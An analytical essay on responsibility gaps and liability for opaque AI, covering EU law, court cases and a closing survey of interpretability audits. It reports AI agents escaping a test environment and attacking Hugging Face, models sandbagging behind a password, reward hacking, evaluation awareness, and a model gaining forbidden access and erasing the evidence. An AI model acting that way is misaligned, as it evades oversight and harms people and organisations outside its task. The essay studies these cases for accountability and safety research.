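Even when harm is foreseeable, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible if too many people were involved. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were tolerating bugs, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

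The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that if a technician typed certain wrong commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't. The technician would then give another dose. So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to see which of them were responsible.

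The insurer's workflow has the same problem. Suppose the developer trained the model on too few photographs of burst pipes, a vendor designed its software to shrink photographs to save money, the manager chose batches of forty, and the employee approved the refusal, and that a different choice by any one of them would have prevented it. Each can truthfully say that any of the others could have prevented the refusal, and none of the four choices looks terrible on its own.

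Every extra agent or vendor adds people to this list and may leave part of the record with another company. Because the model is opaque, their excuses are harder to test. The developer can blame the shrunken photograph and the vendor can blame the model, and nobody can settle the argument by looking inside the model. Rerunning the claim with the original photograph might, if they agree to try.

Still, when four people contribute to a harm, each can deserve a little blame, even if their combined blame seems too small for what happened to the customer.

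### The nearest person

When it is hard to tell who is to blame for a harm, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a human operator who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and was replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over, so by that standard only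 the pilots could have failed.

The best-known AI case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. When it detected that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it could no longer avoid her. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if braking would only soften an impact, and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over.

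Vasquez looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the crash. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, although her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, had removed a second operator from its test cars, and rarely checked recordings of its operators.

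Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

Vasquez was partly at fault, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But it seems unfair that she alone faced criminal charges when Uber had made a foreseeable lapse of attention much more dangerous. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

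Opacity also wasn't the main issue in the Uber case. Investigators reconstructed what the software did almost second by second, and knew who had made the important decisions about the car. Better interpretability might have helped Uber fix the car earlier, but it wouldn't have changed whom the prosecutors charged.

The insurer's employee would be a clearer moral crumple zone than Vasquez, who could see the road. The employee saw only one line, which looked like every correct refusal. Experiments show that people who supervise agents miss many mistakes even when they have more information than that. If the insurer told the customer that "a member of staff reviewed and approved the decision", the statement would be true but would lead her to blame the wrong person.

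### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that arguments about "the" responsibility gap conflate several problems, and they distinguish four. The last column below adds an assessment, not found in their paper, of how much interpretability could help with each.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Would interpretability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted that this claim would fail | Partly, by making more errors foreseeable |
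| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | The employee can't tell the customer why the insurer refused her claim | Yes, if the explanation is accurate and reaches her |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to the public | Dutch tax officials didn't know what had raised a family's risk score | Partly, but agencies and contractors can still withhold information |
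| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | A manager thinks wrong refusals are the software team's problem | Very little |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is not enough to close these gaps, because a few experts might understand a system only long after it caused harm, too late for anyone to have foreseen it. They also argue that explainability isn't always necessary, because someone who deploys a system knowing that it is opaque and unpredictable may be to blame for deploying it.

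This is right about blame but less convincing about explanations. A manager can accept blame for using an opaque agent, but he still can't tell the customer why it read "burst" as "slow leak". To find out, he needs a way to look inside the model or experiment with it.

Better interpretability could also make ignorance harder to excuse. If a cheap scan would have shown that the model gives too much weight to old stains, an insurer that never ran the scan has a much weaker excuse than one that had no scan to run. The culpability gap would then shrink because more people would deserve blame, and some companies might see that as a reason not to run such scans.

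### What would count as human control?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in 2018, which has two conditions.

The "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its people and rules, to respond to the right human reasons and the relevant facts. The machine doesn't need to contain moral principles if the people around it can compensate. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use to understand what it can and can't do. That person must also know that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system's actions, and be able to fulfil that role.

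The employee with the batch of forty doesn't help the insurer meet the tracking condition. The relevant reason is that the insurer owes money for burst pipes, and the relevant fact is that this pipe burst. Her approval would track that fact only if her decision changed when the fact did. But she sees the same line whether the pipe burst or leaked slowly, so she approves the refusal in both cases.

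She doesn't meet the tracing condition either, because nobody has told her what kinds of photographs the agent misreads and she has no time to find out. A head of claims who had studied the test results and had the power to stop the agents could meet it without reviewing any claims. The insurer would still fail the tracking condition if nothing in its workflow could catch the misreading.

An opaque model doesn't make either condition impossible to meet. The insurer could check tracking by replacing a photograph of a slow leak with one of a burst pipe and seeing whether the decision changes. Tracing is harder to judge because the head of claims might know that the agent misreads 2% of water damage claims but not which ones, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't say how much knowledge is enough. They present their proposal as a sketch that needs further work.

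The insurer could give its employee a real chance to catch mistakes by showing her the photographs, telling her which errors testing has found, and letting her stop a refusal without having to justify the delay. If she then approved a refusal without looking at the photographs, it would be fair to blame her.

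## What does the law demand when a decision cannot be explained?

A court can make the insurer pay for the burst pipe without deciding whether anyone is to blame. The policy is a contract, so if it covers burst pipes, the insurer owes the money whatever its agents wrote in the file. Without having to prove anything about a neural network, the customer only has to show that the pipe burst, perhaps with the plumber's invoice.

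Opacity is a bigger legal problem for people who have no such contract, and for those who want reasons as well as money.

### Who answers for a chatbot?

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The real rule, given on another page of the website, was that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt asked for a partial refund and Air Canada refused. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

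In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The result would presumably have been the same if an employee had typed the wrong rule on a web page.

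Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was not a court decision. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools. The principle is hardly surprising, because a company chooses its software and can withdraw it, while the software has no money to compensate anyone.

Moffatt's case was simple because it involved one company and its own website. Suppose the insurer's agent sends a building firm's agent a request for someone to visit a leaking house, and describes the job as "not urgent". The building firm has set up its agent to postpone such jobs, so it delays the visit, and the ceiling collapses. Each firm can truthfully say that its agent worked as intended with the information it had.

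Jenkins and colleagues point out that the law already imposes many duties, but assigns them to particular roles or sectors. The EU's AI Act, for example, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Neither role covers a whole workflow across several firms. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when a duty to monitor, intervene or compensate should pass from one firm to another. Until then, firms can try to settle this by contract, but a contract between the insurer and the building firm may not cover what their agents tell each other.

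### Proving a defect in an opaque product

Someone who sues over a harm usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone suing over a product still has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult when nobody can explain why an AI did what it did.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to make this easier. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

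Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company by itself, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer with the burst pipe couldn't use it to challenge the refusal.

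Suppose a homeowner buys an AI controller that monitors water pressure and closes a valve when a pipe bursts. A pipe bursts, but the valve stays open, and the water does 20,000 euros of damage. She blames the controller, but its manufacturer suggests that the plumber fitted the valve badly.

She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with photographs and a report from another plumber. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, in a form she can understand. It can also protect trade secrets. But the order covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so she can't get an explanation this way if none exists.

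If the manufacturer withholds the logs, the court presumes that the controller was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the flooding, because that is the kind of damage one would expect from a faulty leak detector. The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied a milder version of this idea. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

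Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the evidence might still leave, say, a 65% chance that the controller was defective and a 35% chance that the plumber was at fault. Judges don't usually assign such probabilities, but they help illustrate the presumption's effect. If the judge has to be about 90% sure of a defect, the homeowner loses.

The directive has another presumption that could help the homeowner. She must show that she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case, for instance because of technical complexity, and that the controller was likely defective. If 65% counts as likely, the court must presume a defect. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it has only the same logs and a model it can't explain, so it will probably lose.

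The evidence is the same in both versions of the case. Opacity hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, and the presumption moves that burden to the company that chose to sell an opaque product. The presumption matters less in countries where courts accept whatever is more likely than not, because a 65% probability would be enough there without it.

### When nobody could have found the defect

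A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence seems well suited to opaque models, and a company might argue that it covers defects in any neural network.

A defect can be discoverable even if nobody can find it by inspecting the model, which weakens the argument. If running the controller on a thousand simulated bursts would have exposed the problem, the defence should fail. The test is also objective, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance of a defect that a new interpretability tool would have revealed, even if it didn't use the tool. For a product that the manufacturer can still update, the relevant knowledge includes what people learn after the sale. Member states may also remove the defence under some conditions.

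When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can pursue the others. The victim doesn't have to argue about whose component failed, though the companies may still dispute this among themselves. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A developer therefore can't ignore how its agent might respond to bad information from another firm's agent.

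In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people with other kinds of loss. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Without it, someone who loses money because an agent wrongly rejected an application must usually rely on national law or a more specific right.

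### What counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants one such right. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A company might try to avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores that one company calculates and another uses. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The insurer's employee's case is different because she works in the same company as the agents, but if she approves forty refusals after reading one line about each, a court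 might well decide that the software made the decisions.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, an explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision.

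According to CDBF, a court in Vienna had thought that CK was entitled to information that included the mathematical formula behind the score. The Court of Justice found that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that earlier guidelines hadn't required companies to disclose the full algorithm. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used and how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

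An uninterpretable model can meet some of these requirements. Without looking inside the model, the insurer could remove the email about an old stain, rerun the burst pipe claim, and tell the customer whether the result changed.

But this is easier for a credit score than for an agent. A credit agency can change someone's income from 30,000 to 35,000 euros and calculate the score again. With an agent that reads photographs and emails, the insurer has to guess which of thousands of details to change. If the agent writes "slow leak" in 60 of 100 runs on the same claim, an honest insurer would also have to tell the customer that she might have been paid without any change in her data.

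The words "actually applied" create another difficulty, because the agent's own account of a refusal may be unfaithful. If the insurer sends the customer that account without testing it, the explanation could be understandable and still not meet the court's requirement. Jenkins and colleagues similarly argue that explanations support legal compliance only if they are faithful to the system's behaviour and suitable for their audience.

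Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a further right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even when a person was involved in the decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions.

But it covers only certain uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes credit checks, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home insurance claims don't appear to be on the list, so the customer with the burst pipe would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

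For decisions on the list, a company could describe the role of an opaque model without explaining the model. It might write that an AI system assessed an applicant's health records, put her in a high-risk group, and passed that result to an employee who set the price. The wording doesn't settle whether "main elements" also includes the reason for putting her in that group, which is the important question for uninterpretable models.

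The start date of Article 86 is also confusing. The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk AI this year, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and, according to the current dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so a company could argue that the right does not cover any systems yet.

### Logs, transparency and oversight

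The AI Act also tries to prevent harm by requiring high-risk systems to be easier to supervise.

| Article | Main duty | What it would mean for an opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | A log of its inputs, actions and results, but not necessarily its reasons |
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | Instructions that give its known error rates and limits |
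| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | A supervisor who knows what it gets wrong and can intervene |
| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent supervisors and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Staff with enough training, time and authority to refuse an output |

None of these articles requires anyone to trace an output to the model's internal computation. Article 13 comes closest, but interpreting an output may only require knowing what a label such as "high risk" means and how often it is wrong. A provider that has tested its opaque model carefully and written honest instructions can probably comply.

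Human oversight may be harder to achieve than to document, since experiments show that supervisors miss many of agents' mistakes. Jenkins and colleagues say that a supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A company could give an employee a stop button and the formal authority to use it without giving her enough information to understand the situation.

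A log detailed enough to explain what a medical agent did may also contain a patient's most private information. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting who can see incident records and keeping routine data for less time than evidence a regulator might need.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The new dates apply even if the other standards aren't ready.

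Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly, because companies replace models often. Otherwise, a company could introduce a workflow in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years.

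The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, but some of the most relevant rules for high-risk AI won't apply for another year or more.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

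California alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", and treats this knowledge as a reason OpenAI should have taken more care. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's argument that unpredictable machines can leave nobody to blame. On California's view, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, or explain why the agents carried it out.

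The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove this, foreseeability should be fairly easy to establish. It would be harder if the Hugging Face attack had been the first such incident.

OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply could help OpenAI by suggesting that it was no more careless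 than its competitors, but it could also hurt OpenAI by suggesting that the danger was well known.

In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly because of allegedly misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. The suit doesn't include an ordinary negligence claim. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It also seeks the profits from any misconduct and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. If the court counted every user who saw a misleading statement, it could be far higher.

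As of 17 November, no court had ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, California can't find out some things because OpenAI is withholding them, which a court order could fix.

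### Which rules make interpretability pay?

The rules differ in how strongly they encourage a company to make its AI easier to understand. Suppose the leak controllers cause a million euros of damage a year. The manufacturer could spend 100,000 euros a year to make the model interpretable enough to find some of its faults, which would reduce the damage to 600,000 euros. The table shows what the manufacturer would pay in total under different rules. All the numbers are invented.

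| Rule | Opaque controller | More interpretable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and every victim can prove her case | €1,000,000 | €700,000 |
| Strict liability, but victims can prove only 30% of the damage if the controller is opaque and 60% if it is interpretable | €300,000 | €460,000 |
| Strict liability with presumptions, so victims recover 90% either way | €900,000 | €640,000 |
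| Negligence, and courts don't expect this work as part of reasonable care | €0 | €100,000 |
| Negligence, and courts do expect it | €400,000 | €100,000 |

Strict liability gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce damage, but only if victims can prove their cases. In the second row, the opaque controller does more damage but costs the manufacturer less, because fewer victims can show what went wrong. A presumption removes that advantage. It also gives a manufacturer whose product worked properly a reason to want evidence that it did.

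Strict liability doesn't favour interpretability as such. If 50,000 euros of extra testing prevented the same damage, the manufacturer would sensibly buy the testing instead.

Negligence depends on what courts consider reasonable. As long as few companies inspect the inside of their models, a court may not expect a manufacturer to do so, and one that does pays for work that doesn't reduce its liability. The manufacturer may even be worse off if it finds a fault and fails to fix it, because the victim can then prove that it knew. Once inspection becomes cheap and common, a company that skips it looks careless, so the legal incentive to inspect is strongest when companies need it least. Lawyers can sometimes claim both negligence and strict liability in the same case. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, does so, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and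 Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Liability insurance could weaken or strengthen these incentives. If every manufacturer pays the same premium, one that reduces the damage it causes gains little. If premiums match the expected payouts in the third row, the interpretable controller saves its manufacturer 360,000 euros a year in premiums, well above the cost of the work. But the insurer would have to know that the work prevents damage, and there may be too few past claims to tell. It could more easily give a discount for complete logs, since it can check those and would need them to contest a claim. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on how the new liability rules are working, including whether manufacturers can get insurance.

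## What evidence shows that interpretability makes deployment safer?

A liability insurer could justify charging less for interpretable AI only if interpretability prevented harm. Finding something alarming inside a model is not enough to show this, because researchers might have found the same thing with less effort by testing the model.

A fair comparison would give two teams the same model and budget. One team would study only the model's behaviour, by asking it questions and running it on tasks, while the other could also read its internals. If the team with access to the internals found more faults, the difference would be due to interpretability. Deployment would be safer only if somebody then fixed the faults or kept the model out of use.

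Evidence that interpretability makes deployment safer is stronger when the test conditions are closer to real use. Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately put a fault in a model and others try to find it.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential test of whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or its training data, did not.

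The three successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability helped, although people sometimes cite it as a success for interpretability. The data included documents about the grading flaws, which anyone can read without understanding a neural network. To measure what interpretability added, the researchers would have needed another team with access to the data but not the internals. The exercise is better evidence that auditors need more than the ability to chat with a model.

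### Models that hide their abilities

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, so a model that deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging, could look safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a game to test ways of detecting this. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. The study tried ten detection methods, some of them only after the game had ended.

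They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for deployment. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

The auditors trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Across many tests, the model Cedar had clearly higher deception scores than a model the auditors knew to be harmless. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results. They had some reason for this, because the probes also reacted to harmless quirks that the red team had planted, such as a habit of using double negatives.

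The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. When they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its test scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try this on the task that the other sandbagger did poorly on. Training on a correct answer, which requires access to a model's weights but no understanding of them, was the most effective detection method, although it also improved some honest models.

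Reading the model's internals therefore worked better than reading its answers, but worse than retraining it. The probes might do less well against a determined opponent, since the red team was not allowed to train its models to evade them.

### Comparisons with better questions

Human auditors are expensive and can play such a game only once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so they could repeat the exercise many times with different tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses each time.

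The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool, which didn't use the audited model's internals, had a second AI model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue. The continuations often revealed what the audited model had learned in training.

No tool that used model internals did as well. On the easiest group of models, such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This is discouraging because people want interpretability precisely for models that hide something.

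An interpretability tool can look like the best option if it is compared only with chatting to the model. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", which researchers label with phrases such as "AI regulation". On a model with a planted hostility to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when a second model wrote varied opening words for the audited model's replies.

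Some of the fault lay with the auditing agent. When it investigated a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better auditor might get more out of the same information.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) matched budgets more strictly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to break a safety policy. They also trained some models to explain their real rule and others to give a false one, while the rest learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

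When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each input raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing, which tries to follow a computation through the network, gave a reliable benefit. Examining a model's internals can therefore help when its own explanation doesn't, but the gain was small even though the rules were simple.

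Whether interpretability helps an auditor also depends on the type of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted medical biases. All three interpretability methods helped the auditor find biases about race, but one made the auditor worse at finding biases about age.

### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may leave unusually clear traces inside a model because researchers create it with brief, narrow training. The misreading of the burst pipe wouldn't come from such training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that models had developed on their own.

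In one case, a model gave the range of numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the code's labels, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. It replaced them with "a" and "b", and the model's errors fell from 26 in 30 attempts to one.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked other AI models to predict the results. Some predictors saw only the original conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading internals, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI agent had spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

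The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In cases where changing the prompt did alter the behaviour, one tool that describes a model's activations in English stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In the burst pipe claim, this would be like a tool reporting "old stain" and "slow leak" without showing whether the stain led to the finding.

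A complete experimental investigation cost only about $1 to $2. An AI investigator can propose and try 5 to 15 changes by itself, so an engineer who replays a failed claim doesn't have to think of them all. But Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictors alter the model's internals, so their result isn't evidence against methods that alter them.

### Checks before release

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model, contains perhaps the best example of examining a model's internals to find something that ordinary tests had missed. In 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself, it never did. But in over 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

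Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations associated with this evaluation awareness. For example, they recorded its activations after a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and after one introducing a real scenario, then subtracted one set from the other to get a "fictional" pattern. They reran the tests while pushing the activations away from this pattern, and did the same with 13 other patterns.

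The model now mentioned tests less often. With some patterns suppressed, it also misbehaved in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance of the model would have caused it.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any interference. Anthropic concluded that the new model did behave better, but that part of the improvement depended on recognising tests. This finding is more informative than a score of zero for anyone deciding whether to use the model. However, suppressing the new model's awareness of being tested may have impaired its reasoning and so exaggerated the problem. In separate tests about financial crime, the new model never misbehaved, even with that awareness suppressed.

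Anthropic didn't compare the cost of this work with the cost of building more realistic tests, which might have answered the same question. It said it needed those tests as well, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests wouldn't show how it behaves in real use.

### Reading activations in English

More recent audits use natural language autoencoders, the tool whose descriptions rarely mentioned causes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the tool as two models trained together. The first turns a set of activations into an English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

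These tools have found things that the audited model didn't write down. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterized the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, which helped to rule out innocent tidying. The clean-up itself was visible in the record of the model's actions.

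However, a description can be false and still earn a high reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the usual score, about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, measures how much of the activations the second model recovers. The score compares lists of numbers, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences are true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make them less common.

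Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a reward for accuracy near the end of training. This made the tool better at several tasks, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, even a better tool of this kind couldn't show the insurer whether the email about an old stain caused the refusal. The current tool also takes too much computation to use on every word of a long transcript.

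### Did any of this change a release?

Anthropic now uses a model's internals to score its evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. An AI investigator reads what interpretability tools show about each test transcript, and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that recognising the test seems to have shaped a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

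cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A choice shaped by suspicion could be a more cautious one, or merely a differently worded refusal. Suppressing the awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is one way to find out, so this seems a fair request.

It is hard to find a release decision that interpretability evidence changed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability among the evidence Anthropic uses, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. An outsider could not easily tell what Anthropic would have decided if any one of these had been missing.

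In one discouraging earlier case, Anthropic gave specialists in alignment, interpretability and security 24 hours to examine Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it as an agent. They ran about 12 kinds of assessment but missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only when staff used the model under monitoring, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card. They had very little time, though, and the behavioural tests missed this behaviour too.

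Examining the internals of Mythos 5 produced a relevant warning, but it did not prevent a later attack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit and appeared to be aware at the time that they were transgressive. Anthropic released the model anyway, and in July it attacked real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity test.

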